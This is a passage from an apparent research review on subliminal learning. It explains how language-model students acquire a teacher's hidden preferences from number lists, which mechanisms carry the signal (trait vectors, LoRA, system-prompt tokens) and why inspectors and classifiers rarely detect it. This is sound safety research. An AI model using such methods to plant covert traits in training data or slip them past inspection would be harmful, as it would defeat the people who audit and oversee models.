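A correlation with body weight might have some other cause, so Kim and Choi also intervened inside the model. They obtained a *size direction* by subtracting the model's state under a prompt about "tiny" from its state under one about "huge", and a *speed direction* in the same way from "slow" and "fast". Although none of these prompts named an animal, an animal teacher's position along the size direction had a correlation of about 0.7 with the animal's real weight through most of the later layers. The model evidently takes the animal's size into account while it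 writes numbers, although the request has nothing to do with size.

They then held the state's size and speed components at the neutral model's values, from layer 10 to the last layer, while all 28 teachers wrote new lists. For comparison, they did the same with two random directions.

| | No intervention | Size and speed held at neutral | Random directions held at neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the balance between animals (standard deviation, points) | 2.8 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
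| Correlation with speed | 0.57 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with weight | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The intervention halved the spread and removed the link with speed, so these directions help produce the differences between the teachers' numbers. The link with weight mostly survived in the finished lists, but it weakened more, from 0.62 to 0.27, in a separate test that used the model's average predicted first digit. The intervention also wasn't perfectly precise, because it raised the average balance of all the animals by 5.8 points. Shifting a neutral context along the size direction supports the same conclusion. Adding half a unit of that direction raised the expected first digit by 0.90, and subtracting half a unit lowered it by 0.62. No single animal prompt moved it as far.

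The effect extends beyond animals. In Qwen3-4B, the directions for size, speed, temperature, pleasure and arousal largely coincide, as if the model had a general scale of intensity. Across 60 traits, which included colours, emotions, weather and countries, the expected first digit rose with the trait's temperature rating (correlation 0.49). From the same starting numbers, a teacher with a love of orange continued with 863, 681, 861, 683, and one with a love of ice continued with 168, 164, 160, 156.

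How much of this meaning the lists carry depends on what their symbols can express. Kim and Choi also asked for lists made of the clothing sizes S, M, L and X. X was 4.0 percentage points more common with a prompt about "huge" than with one about "tiny", and S was 3.9 points less common. When the lists used the letters B, D, K and P, the same change of prompt changed no letter's frequency by more than half a point.

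In strings of the DNA letters A, C, G and T, teachers with faster animals wrote more Cs (a correlation of 0.62). This link is regular and depends on a real property of the animal, but nobody could have predicted that the letter for speed would be C. So meaning can determine how traits are ordered even when the choice of symbol is arbitrary.

### Do similar traits produce similar numbers?

The random-network account implies that the numbers produced by a preference for lions needn't resemble those produced by a preference for tigers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested this kind of claim with sets of 30 related traits, such as 30 colours or 30 animals. For each colour, they measured how a prompt about loving it changed Qwen2.5-7B's probabilities for the next two-digit number, from 00 to 99. They subtracted the average change over all 30 colours to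 isolate what distinguished each one, then compared the results. Similar colours tended to produce similar changes, roughly following hue families.

The students showed the same grouping. Zhao and Zhong trained a student on each teacher's output and measured how much more probable every possible answer had become. In all 30 settings, which combined different models, trait families and kinds of output, a student's gains were larger for traits related to the teacher's than for unrelated ones. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 of those, a trait from the same family did. For example, training on the output of a teacher that loves emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

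The student results are weaker evidence about the code than the comparison of number shifts. A student that had learned exactly the emerald teacher's disposition might still say "green" more often, because the two words are related in the model. Comparing number shifts avoids this problem and also helps predict what students learn. For colours, the similarity between two teachers' number shifts correlated at 0.50 with the transfer between different colours. However, the comparison covers only the first number after the request, so longer lists could diverge more.

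The way a model scores tokens gives a reason to expect this. If prompts about lions and tigers move the model's final state in similar directions, they must move the digits' scores in similar ways. A real model is less orderly, but it doesn't seem to scramble related traits the way a deep random network might.

Zhao and Zhong also replaced the numbers with 100 randomly chosen tokens that contained no ordinary letters or digits. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next symbol rather than from finished lists. The pattern of transfer between families was much the same as with numbers, with correlations of 0.76 for cities, 0.96 for animals and 0.77 for colours. So related traits behave alike even when the symbols have no evident connection to them. For these models, Hadley and Gultepe seem largely right that the choice of symbols is arbitrary, but wrong that similar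 traits needn't have similar codes.

Another apparent rule, that an animal's coupling to numbers depends on how likely the model was to name that animal anyway, turned out to be mostly an artefact of how coupling is measured. In Chauhan and Shah's tests of prompts about loved numbers, this dependence looked strong (an R² of 0.699). But the usual measure of coupling divides the animal's probability with the number prompt by its probability without it. Comparing this ratio with the probability without the prompt creates a correlation by itself, because the same quantity is on both sides. When Chauhan and Shah used the absolute rise in probability instead, the R² fell to 0.093.

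### What repeats and what doesn't

Size and speed are too crude to identify an animal, but the full pattern of shifts can identify it reliably. Kim and Choi split each teacher's answers into two halves and recorded how often each character appeared at each position in a number. After removing what the teachers had in common, they checked whether each animal's pattern in one half was closer to its own pattern in the other half than to any other animal's. It was for 93% to 100% of the 28 animals.

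The other differences between the animals are only partly known. Kim and Choi attributed 27% to 32% of the trait-specific part of the model's state to the trait's meaning and 27% to 31% to the form of its name. Both affect the digits, but the effect of meaning is 1.6 times as strong. The part that comes from the name is arbitrary in the same way the name is, because no fact about the bird explains why English speakers call it an owl.

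The prompts "You love ravens" and "You often think about ravens" also produced similar trait-specific patterns. Correlations between the two wordings were 0.46 to 0.78 for the same animal and slightly negative for different animals. The same-animal correlations are well below 1, so the exact wording affects the numbers too.

In a harder test, Kim and Choi banned the teachers from writing certain characters at certain positions, which forced them to produce different lists. They used six sets of bans, four for numbers and two for hexadecimal strings, and applied each set to eight animal teachers. In 45 of 48 cases, the pattern in one half of a teacher's answers was closest to that teacher's own pattern in the other half. Chance would give six. So within any one set of bans, the trait shifted the output in a repeatable way.

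This consistency appears only across many answers. Each half in the ban test contained 12,288 answers, or about 98,000 new numbers. The consistency also does not usually come from overusing a single digit. Without any bans, only two of the eight animal teachers wrote some character at some position noticeably more often than the other animal teachers did. A dictionary for this code would therefore have to list many small shifts for each trait, and a reader would need thousands of answers to identify a trait.

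Teachers that acquire their preference through training are less consistent than prompted ones. For each trait, Kim and Choi trained two teachers that differed only in their random seed. To see how the trait affected the rest of the vocabulary, they banned the format's own symbols, such as every digit in a list of numbers, and compared what the teachers wrote instead. Agreement between the two teachers was mostly below 20% of the maximum that the amount of data allowed. Agreement between two wordings of a trait prompt in Qwen was 44% to 93% of that maximum.

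The trained teachers did have something in common. Kim and Choi used one teacher's trait vector to pick its twin's matching pattern from eight candidates. They succeeded in 28 to 42 of 96 cases, compared with 12 expected by chance. Two training runs produce slightly different weights, which may be enough to make much of the code different.

### A different model, a different code

If much of the code depends on accidents in a model's weights, another model should have a different one. Blank and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, using four animals and six emotions. They extracted a trait vector for each trait from each model. Each model then predicted text that both models had written under the trait prompts, once with its own trait vector added to its state and once without. If the vector reduces the loss, the model's own version of the trait helps it to predict the text:

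relative reduction = (loss without the vector − loss with it) / loss without it

The vectors reliably helped each model predict its own text. But when OLMo predicted Qwen's numbers, the loss was higher with OLMo's vectors than without them, because OLMo's version of a trait favoured numbers that Qwen's version didn't.

This conclusion is weakened by the fact that OLMo's vectors also made no difference when OLMo predicted Qwen's ordinary prose, where the traits were allowed to show openly. A good vector for happiness should help predict happy text from any model. Some of the failure on numbers may therefore be because these vectors work poorly on another model's writing in general, and not only because the two number codes differ.

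Closely related models are better at predicting each other's numbers. Blank and colleagues repeated the test with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, two versions from the same family. Each version's vectors helped it predict the other's numbers, though less than they helped with its own. The code appears to change gradually as models diverge.

Even whether a trait prompt raises or lowers the numbers can differ between models. Across Kim and Choi's 60 traits, the prompt made Qwen3-4B's numbers larger for 54 traits and Llama-3.2-3B's numbers smaller for 41.

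Two unrelated models' codes may still overlap a little. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different base models, and they note that Schrodi and colleagues did too. Learned associations, such as the one between size and large numbers, are a plausible source of the overlap because different models learn from much the same human writing. Accidental connections are a less likely source because separate training runs are unlikely to produce the same ones.

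### Liking owls or only thinking about them

The usual trait prompt mentions owls and describes the model as loving them, so the numbers might reflect the topic, the attitude or both.

Most of the shift is common to all the traits, so it reflects neither. Kim and Choi found that this common part grows with the number of clauses about the target. One clause contributed about 0.8 to 1.1 units, two about 1.7 to 1.8, and three about 2.0. Raising the neutral model's temperature didn't reproduce the common part.

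The trait-specific part of the code depends much more on the topic than on the attitude toward it. Prompts about loving an animal and prompts about merely thinking about it give similar patterns. The attention heads that fetch the animal's name while the model writes numbers pass it on with the same strength, to within 2%, whether the prompt is about love or hate.

The models do keep some information about the attitude, though. A classifier with access to the model's full state could tell love from hate with 71% to 100% accuracy at the positions where Qwen and Llama choose their numbers. Attitude also seems to affect the digits. In Qwen, the correlation between an animal's weight and the size of the numbers was 0.79 for prompts about loving the animal, 0.76 for prompts that only mentioned it, and 0.46 for prompts about hating it. A sentence about hate also produced less than half of the usual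 common shift in Qwen, but the full shift in Llama.

When a teacher acquires the trait through training, the topic can outweigh the attitude, even if the training includes both liking and disliking. Kim and Choi taught models to like some animals and dislike others in answers to separate kinds of question. The models learned the difference and expressed it when asked. But inside lists of numbers, Qwen's internal push towards the animal's name was about equally strong for liked and disliked animals. In Llama, it was about twice as strong for liked ones.

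What students learn looks more like a real preference than just a habit of mentioning the teacher's favourite animal, though the habit is part of it. Blank and colleagues report that a student trained on a cat lover's numbers never answers "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. A student with only the habit should sometimes give that answer. Feng and colleagues found the habit when they asked students for things like a short story, and the teacher's animal often turned up. Many of these students answered "Qwen", the name of the model, when asked for a favourite animal, but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

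These results could also arise if the numbers encode mostly the topic of cats rather than a preference for them. Training may make a student more likely to mention cats, and it may then name them as its favourite because language models tend to describe animals favourably. If so, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that hates cats would also name cats as its favourite. Training students on such numbers and asking for both their favourite and least favourite animals would distinguish the two explanations.

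## Why can a copy of the model learn the preference from the numbers?

Students vary widely in how much of a preference they acquire. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained students from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Ministral-8B, with teachers that each preferred one of ten animals, or a particular actor or politician. For each trait, they trained students with five random seeds and compared the students' odds of naming the teacher's favourite with those of control students.

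Qwen students trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Donald Trump named him in about 78% of their answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control students. Preferences for politicians generally passed to students more strongly than preferences for animals. Qwen students whose teacher preferred elephants, dogs or tigers, however, named that animal less often than the controls did. Ministral students hardly changed for any trait. When van der Weijden and colleagues asked the teachers to continue chess openings instead of lists of numbers, students still acquired preferences, but more weakly.

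Training also made students less likely to answer properly. Qwen normally gives a valid one-word answer 99% of the time when asked for a favourite animal. Among students of animal-loving teachers, this fell to about 50%, and most of the invalid answers were not refusals. This may explain some of the apparent reversals, because a student that gives fewer valid answers names every animal less often.

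For nearly every animal that Van der Weijden and colleagues tested in Qwen, the transfer grew stronger as the numbers shrank from three digits to two and then to one. They had expected the opposite, since a shorter number leaves less room for a signal. They suggest that short numbers concentrate the signal in fewer distinct tokens, but that can't be quite right for Qwen, which writes one digit per token and so uses the same ten digit tokens at every length. Perhaps the transfer is stronger because every digit in a one-digit list comes just after a separator, so the student repeatedly trains on the same kind of choice.

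### A step towards the teacher

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues gives a reason to expect some transfer. In Madl's restatement, the teacher and student start from the same weights, and the student takes one small *gradient step*, the change to its weights that most quickly makes its output more like the teacher's. That step can move the student's weights towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction, but not away.

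The reasoning is short if the student minimises the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Let Δ be the change that fine-tuning made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of how strongly each output responds to each weight. For small changes:

teacher's outputs − student's outputs ≈ JΔ

student's first step ∝ Jᵀ(JΔ)

(first step) · Δ ∝ (JΔ) · (JΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The last line is a square, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's fine-tuning had no effect on these outputs. The argument holds whatever the outputs are about, so training on numbers can move weights that also affect a model's favourite animal. But the student must start from the same weights as the teacher. Otherwise, the difference between their outputs is no longer JΔ, and the result can have either sign.

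A made-up model with only two weights shows how little the theorem guarantees. The first weight mainly affects the favourite animal, and the second mainly affects digits. Fine-tuning a teacher to love owls raises its first weight by 1. The score of the digit 7 rises by 0.1 for each unit increase in the first weight and by 1 for each unit increase in the second, so the teacher's score for 7 rises by 0.1. A student that learns to match this score raises its weights by about 0.01 and 0.1. It then writes 7 as often as the teacher does, but it has made only 1% of the change that made the teacher love owls.

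More varied data can close the gap. For example, the data could include another request for which the score of 7 still rises by 0.1 per unit of the first weight but falls by 1 per unit of the second. The teacher's score for 7 is again 0.1 higher. The copy can now match the teacher exactly on both requests only by raising the first weight by 1 and leaving the second unchanged.

The theorem therefore shows that a step can't point away from the teacher, but not how far the student will move. It also describes a single small step, while real training takes many, usually with an optimiser that rescales them. And it doesn't directly cover the standard owl experiment, where the teacher is prompted. Hu and colleagues describe the theorem as applying to a teacher that is a fine-tuned version of the student. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the student, so Δ is zero and there are no different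 weights for the student to move towards.

### How well the first step is aimed

Madl turned the theorem's yes-or-no answer into a quantity called *coverage*, the cosine of the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's change in weights:

coverage = cos(first step, Δ)

Coverage is 1 if the first step points straight at the teacher and 0 if it is at right angles to that direction. In the two-weight example, coverage is about 0.1 with the first request alone and 1 with both.

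Madl tested coverage in a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has some extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, with no training on the extra outputs. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It could then recognise digits with accuracy well above chance, although it had never seen one in training.

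The student's accuracy on digits depended on the kind of noise. Across 54 kinds, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.95 with coverage. The size of the first step predicted accuracy poorly, with a correlation of −0.36. Madl then predicted the accuracy for five new kinds of noise before training any students on them, and the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points on average. Madl had expected one of the five, noise with only fine detail, to transfer little. But its coverage of 0.056 implied an accuracy of 81.5%, and the students reached 82.5%.

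A coverage of 0.056 is far more than chance would produce. This network has roughly 270,000 weights below its output layer, and two random directions among that many weights typically have a cosine of about 0.002. The first step was still almost at right angles to the teacher's direction, so most of it may be irrelevant to the trait, but the part along the teacher's direction adds up if it recurs at every step.

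Coverage was much less useful in language models. The single-token preferences described earlier spread through a token's neighbours in the output embedding, and their transfer didn't depend on a shared starting point. In Qwen, coverage predicted their transfer no better than chance. Coverage also can't be computed for a prompted teacher, because there is no change in weights to compare the first step with.

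### The student's own vector

A prompted teacher's internal state differs from the student's. The trait vector summarises that difference, and Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a similar vector from the numbers, a process they call *steering vector distillation*.

The earlier toy model shows how digits alone could teach it. There, the trait added (0, 0.2) to the state, which made 7 about 1.13 times as likely as 3. In a list of numbers "owl" has almost no chance, so consider only the choice between 7 and 3. To make 7 likelier, training pushes the student's state along the difference between the two digits' output rows:

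(1, 0.3) − (1, −0.3) = (0, 0.6)

This is the same direction as the trait. The student matches the teacher's digits once its state has moved by 0.2. If the same shift is present when someone asks for an animal, the probability of "owl" rises from 18.3% to 21.5%, just as it did in the teacher. A real state has thousands of dimensions, and a single choice between two digits gives information about only one of them, so the student needs many different choices to recover the whole shift.

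Blank and colleagues looked for this shift in real students. They gave the student and the original model the same requests with the same neutral prompt, then averaged the difference between their states to get a *student vector*. The cosine between this vector and the teacher's trait vector rose steadily during training, but stayed near 0.1 for students of a neutral teacher. Part of the resemblance could come from what all the trait prompts have in common, so the researchers subtracted that part. Each student's vector still resembled its own teacher's and was nearly unrelated to the other teachers'.

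Adding the vector to the original model also made that model name the animal much more often. When Blank and colleagues reset the student's state along this one direction to its value in the original model, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. With a fine-tuned teacher, the same intervention removed over 80%.

When Blank and colleagues added even random vectors to a teacher's state, students trained on its numbers moved in the matching directions, though they didn't acquire any recognisable trait. So a student may always learn the teacher's vector, but its favourite animal changes only if that vector represents something in the model. Results for 16 animals in Qwen fit this idea. Students acquired more of the preference for an animal when its vector had a stronger effect on the original model's stated favourite (a correlation of 0.75). The vectors for raccoons, rabbits,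 giraffes and frogs had no effect, and students didn't acquire those preferences.

The account also explains why the student should be a copy of the model that generated the numbers. The same vector shifts the digits differently in another model, so a student built from a different model would learn some other direction from the numbers. Blank and colleagues trained students of several sizes on numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. The share of answers naming cats rose from 2% to about 68% in students that were copies of the 7B model. In Qwen2.5 students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, it changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

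### Is one vector enough?

Hadley and Gultepe found a result that seems to contradict this. They compared students of prompted teachers with students of *steered* teachers, which got their preference from a vector added to their state rather than from a prompt. LoRA training added something very close to the teacher's vector to the steered teachers' students, with a sharp peak at the layer where the teacher had received it. Students of prompted teachers showed no such peak, even when they had learned the preference just as well.

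Hadley and Gultepe then froze the student's weights and trained only a single vector, added to its state after one layer. The student picked up the preference more strongly than with ordinary LoRA training when the numbers came from a steered teacher, but it consistently picked up no preference when they came from a prompted teacher.

Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers compared different vectors. Hadley and Gultepe took theirs from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues took theirs from the trait prompt itself, with requests for numbers. A student could easily learn the second vector without resembling the first. This difference doesn't explain why training a vector from scratch failed, because that test didn't depend on any comparison.

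The failure is compatible with much of what Blank and colleagues found. They extracted their vector from a student already trained with LoRA, and a vector can work even if it is hard to find by training a single vector at one layer. For Qwen, they also added the student vector at every layer. The two groups mostly used different models, with Blank and colleagues running their main tests on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, and Hadley and Gultepe running theirs on Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

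A prompt does more than a single vector can. When Blank and colleagues added the teacher's vector to Qwen without the cat prompt, the model got better at predicting the cat lover's numbers, but only about a third as much as with the prompt. They also acknowledge that the student vector doesn't account for all of the preference Qwen acquired. Their evidence supports the claim that a vector carries much of the trait in some students, but it doesn't show that a vector is all that students learn from a prompted teacher. In the models Hadley and Gultepe used, it may not be the main thing students learn.

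### Where the student keeps the preference

In the toy model, the student names owls more often only if the shift it learned from digits is also present when someone asks about animals. A list of numbers and a question about animals have little in common, so it isn't obvious why the shift should carry over.

Nief and colleagues found that it depends on the parts of the text that stay the same. Qwen has a default system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, and a helpful assistant. In the usual experiment this prompt comes before both the number requests in training and the animal questions afterwards. Nief and colleagues trained and tested students with different combinations of this prompt, an otherwise similar one about ChatGPT and OpenAI, and an empty one. These are the percentages of answers that named wolves, for students of a wolf-loving teacher:

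| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

Each column shows results for one test prompt, and the students trained with that prompt always have the highest figure. But students don't always learn the preference, even when the training and test prompts match. When Nief and colleagues used the ChatGPT prompt for both, students of a teacher with a preference for owls named owls no more than 1.5% of the time.

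Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA additions on and off for individual tokens to find where in the text the learned change acts. Students kept most of the preference for cats or eagles when the additions were active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and lost nearly all of it when the additions were active everywhere except at that word. Most of the effect came from MLPs in the first half of the layers. When the system prompt was empty, the effect moved to the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, which are also the same in training and testing. Without those markers, students acquired no preference.

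This suggests that, while learning to predict the numbers, the student changes how it processes a few tokens in the default prompt that precedes every request. Attention carries information from these tokens to later ones, so the change affects both the digits the student predicts in training and the animal it names in testing. The default prompt then acts somewhat like the teacher's prompt, which the student was not given.

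It may also help explain why Hadley and Gultepe found no vector in the students of prompted teachers. They averaged the change over the answer tokens, while Blank and colleagues took the student vector from the prompt tokens. A change concentrated in the prompt could be clear in Blank and colleagues' measurement but faint in Hadley and Gultepe's.

### Does it depend on LoRA?

The addition that LoRA makes to a weight matrix W₀ is a product of two thin matrices:

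W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The *rank* r is the number of independent directions the addition can use, and α scales the addition. At rank 1, the addition is one fixed vector whose strength depends on how well the input matches one learned pattern. This is similar to a steering vector that switches on at particular tokens, such as "Qwen". Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, the strongest direction alone in the trained addition could reproduce most of the preference.

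The amount of transfer first rises and then falls as the rank increases. These are the percentages of answers naming each animal after training with Qwen's default prompt:

| LoRA rank | Cat | Wolf | Owl | Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 9.5 | 8.9 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 16.6 |
| 8 | 39.0 | 20.8 | 10.9 | 22.8 |
| 32 | 12.3 | 50.4 | 16.1 | 21.1 |
| 64 | 10.6 | 46.3 | 21.4 | 35.3 |
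| 128 | 1.4 | 37.1 | 13.5 | 71.9 |
| 512 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 0.9 | 6.5 |

The best rank differs between animals, so an experiment at one rank can easily miss a preference that would transfer at another. Nief and colleagues found no effect with *full fine-tuning*, which trains all the weights directly. Blank and colleagues got the same result in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They suggest that a student could fit the numbers either by memorising how often each digit appears or by acquiring the preference. Similarly, in the two-weight example, the first weight barely moves if the second is free to account for the digits. A student that can change its weights in only a few directions may have to use one that also affects its preference for an animal, while a student with many directions available can fit the digits separately.

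But Kim and Choi did find an effect when they trained all the weights. They trained one Qwen3-4B student on a raven lover's numbers and another on a snail lover's. They then compared the probabilities each student gave to "raven" and "snail" in answers to questions about preferences, rather than counting favourite animals. The log of the ratio of "raven" to "snail" was higher in the raven lover's student by 0.036, 0.036 and 0.016 for three separately generated datasets. A difference of 0.036 means that the odds of "raven" against "snail" were about 3.7% higher. If the two names were otherwise equally likely, that would change the share of ravens by less than one percentage point, which a count of favourite animals would probably miss.

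So full fine-tuning may weaken the effect without eliminating it. This is uncertain because Kim and Choi also used a different model, about 3,000 answers instead of 10,000, and only 80 training steps. Madl also trained all the weights and found large effects, but those student models usually learned from the teacher's full probabilities, which contain much more information than a sampled list.

Researchers also disagree about whether the transfer depends on the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found that students acquired preferences with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent. They traced the failure to a small fraction of LoRA weights with very large gradients, which outweighed the weak but consistent push along the trait vector. Nief and colleagues found similar transfer with both kinds of optimiser, but Blank and colleagues couldn't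 reproduce that result using the same settings. Kim and Choi measured their small effect with plain gradient descent, which suggests that Adam isn't strictly necessary.

### Giving the student somewhere to write

Hu and colleagues could recover a teacher's prompt from its numbers even when students trained on those numbers had learned no preference. The information was evidently in the numbers, so they suspected that the usual training was bad at extracting it. If the student's task is to imitate a missing prompt, training that more closely resembles learning a prompt should work better.

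They tried this in two ways. First, they added 16 meaningless tokens, either random words and fragments or random emojis, to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. This gave the student more fixed tokens to store the change in. Second, they trained only the input embedding, the table that turns each token into the vector that enters the first layer. This let training directly change what the default prompt's tokens contribute.

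Both changes increased the transfer, and they produced it even in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. Students based on those two models had hardly changed under the usual LoRA recipe, even after Hu and colleagues readjusted its learning rate to make transfer as likely as possible. Training only the output embedding had less effect than training the input embedding, although the two tables are the same size.

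The embedding result is hard to reconcile with the claim that subliminal learning is purely a LoRA artefact, because this training doesn't use LoRA. It fits better with Nief and colleagues' other finding, that the preference is located in tokens that appear in both training and testing. LoRA at a suitable rank may be just one way of getting a student to learn that solution.

It also makes negative results less reassuring. The Llama models looked resistant until the training changed. The same could be true of Ministral, although Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest that whatever protects it might be worth identifying. Llama-3.1-8B gives inconsistent results even under fairly similar training recipes. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in it, while the students that Hadley and Gultepe trained on a prompted teacher's numbers named the right animal nearly every time. Hadley and Gultepe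 used 30,000 answers instead of 10,000 and a slightly different trait prompt, but nobody has shown which difference matters.

### Which numbers teach the preference

The student can learn about the trait only where the teacher's probabilities differ from its own. At each position in a list, the average push on the score of token t is:

P(t | teacher) − P(t | student)

Where the two models agree, the pushes from individual answers cancel out on average and add only noise. The models agree at many positions in a list. For example, after a complete three-digit number, both are nearly certain to write a separator.

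The signal sits mostly in a minority of tokens. Kim and Choi identified the 12% of tokens where the probabilities of their raven-loving and snail-loving teachers diverged. Students trained only on those tokens showed 1.17 times the usual transfer, compared with 0.14 times for students trained on the rest. This result is more likely because transfer was measured as the difference between the raven lover's student and the snail lover's. Tokens with similar probabilities under both teachers should affect both students equally, so their effects should cancel out.

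Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left the divergence tokens out of training. As noted earlier, leaving out the number tokens entangled with the animal didn't prevent the effect. Madl, by contrast, nearly eliminated the transfer of a single-token preference by leaving out the favoured token's nearest neighbours in the output embedding. The student's probability of the favoured token fell from 0.49 to 0.33 without the 5 nearest neighbours, to 0.21 without 20, and to 0.03 without 100. Leaving out the same number of random tokens of similar frequency made no difference.

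These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers masked tokens in different ways. Schrodi and colleagues, like Kim and Choi, left out particular positions in the teacher's lists, regardless of the digit there. Madl left out particular vocabulary entries at every position. Madl's students also learned directly about the favoured token's neighbours, whereas a student trained on sampled digits must rely on the digits that the preference happened to change.

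Chance partly determines which digits those are. Nief and colleagues found that sampling a new set of numbers from the same teacher changed the amount of transfer much more than repeating the training on the same numbers. They also found that a preference for cats transferred most strongly when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, while a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suggest that this difference depends on how confident the teacher is at the divergence tokens. If the trait changes which digit is most likely, always choosing the most likely digit puts the new one in the data every time. But if the trait only raises a digit's probability from, say, 30% to 35% while another digit remains more likely, always choosing the most likely digit keeps the change out of the data.

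## Why does inspecting the numbers reveal so little?

The student picks up the preference from small changes in thousands of choices. A person who reads the same lists sees only numbers, and the language models that researchers have asked to judge them have rarely done much better. The preference is hard to detect because the changes are small, an unbiased model's numbers are already uneven, inspectors rarely have a matched control, the changes could be in many places, and nobody knows which number patterns correspond to which traits.

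### The numbers are uneven without any trait

A biased teacher would be easier to spot if an unbiased model used all numbers equally often. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the exact probability that a model gives to each number when asked for a random one. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B came fairly close to an even spread over the numbers from 1 to 30. Moving 11% of its probability would have made them all equally likely, compared with 78% for the chat version. In all fifteen pairs of models that Ansari compared, the version trained to follow instructions spread its choices less evenly than the base version. The most extreme was the chat version of Gemma-3-4B, which chose 17 practically every time when its answer began with "Answer:".

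When picking numbers between 1 and 100, the chat models almost never choose 1 or a multiple of ten, and most of them favour odd numbers. But the favourite number varies, even between closely related models. For numbers up to 30, Gemma-3-4B's favourite was 17, Gemma-3-1B's was 15 and Llama-3.1-8B's was 14, so one model's numbers are a poor guide to what to expect from another.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same kind of concentration in OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they asked it for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 instead in 52% of calls.

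Longer lists hide these habits better. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked Llama 3.1 models for ten random numbers from 0 to 10 in a single answer. The overall frequencies were closer to even than when the models wrote one number at a time, partly because the chat models rarely repeated a number within a list. The chat models' lists most often had no repeats, while the base models' lists and truly random lists most often had three. Only about one in 650 truly random lists has no repeats. People also avoid repeats when they make up random numbers, so a chat model's list may look more random to a human reader than a truly random one.

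The lists in subliminal learning experiments also contain patterns because the request usually asks the model to continue a short sequence and doesn't mention randomness. In one example from Kim and Choi, Qwen3-4B with a neutral prompt received 101, 723 and 247 and continued with 865, 682, 490, 217, 654, 471, 288, 105. Each of the last three numbers is 183 less than the one before. In another example, the model with a neutral prompt counted down in steps of 111, from 464 to 353, 242 and 131. An inspector could easily mistake either run for a hidden code, although neither is related to a trait.

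The same problem appears across a whole dataset. The teacher that preferred pandas and its control both had peaks at numbers such as 123 and 678. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that the task causes this unevenness and that no specific number carries the preference for pandas. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is harder to establish from a plot of individual numbers, because a slight rise in one number out of a thousand would be invisible next to such peaks.

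### One list at a time

Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to tell the teacher's lists from the control's. Its AUC was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and they conclude that the two distributions aren't meaningfully separable. But their Qwen students trained on the panda lists named pandas more often, so the lists must have differed from the control's in some way.

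The classifier may have lacked the right information. A logistic regression multiplies each feature of a list by a weight and adds up the results. Van der Weijden and colleagues don't report which features they used. If they used counts of digits or numbers, the classifier could detect only changes in how often each digit or number appeared.

Overall character frequencies are weak evidence of which model produced a single list. For Kim and Choi's raven-loving teacher, the differences from the control add up to about 8.5 percentage points across all characters and positions. Spread evenly over ten digits in three positions, that is less than 0.3 points each. By a rough calculation, the best possible classifier using only those frequencies would reach an AUC of about 0.54 on one list of eight numbers, where 0.5 is chance. Even if eight of the thirty digit-position combinations accounted for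 the whole difference, the AUC would still be below 0.6.

A single list can contain much more evidence than this. Amram's detector, which had the exact model and prompts, reached 0.97 on one list. That result came from a different model, so the comparison is loose, but context probably explains part of the gap, because the trait can make a digit more likely after one series of numbers and less likely after another.

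Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without the trait writes a 7 half the time in each of two equally common situations. The trait raises this to 60% in one situation and lowers it to 40% in the other. The teacher, which has the trait, still writes a 7 half the time overall, so counting all its sevens can't reveal the difference. For a reader who can tell the two situations apart, each choice adds an average of about 0.02 to the natural logarithm of the odds that the writer has the trait. The expected evidence reaches odds of 20 to 1 after about 150 choices, the number of digits in five lists of ten three-digit numbers. A real model encounters countless situations, and in practice only its own probabilities show what the trait does in each.

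Even an AUC of 0.53 doesn't mean that two large datasets look alike. If an inspector adds up the scores of k independent lists, and the scores follow a roughly normal distribution, the AUC becomes

AUC for k lists = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one list))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Starting from 0.53, the formula gives about 0.66 for 30 lists and 0.99 for 1,000. The formula also fits Amram's base-model scores for owl lists against ordinary ones. Starting from 0.54 for a single list, it predicts 0.71 for 30, and the measured value was 0.70. So if the 0.53 reflects a real difference rather than sampling error, the same classifier could separate whole datasets almost perfectly, though it would still need labelled examples of both kinds to learn from.

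### Asking another model

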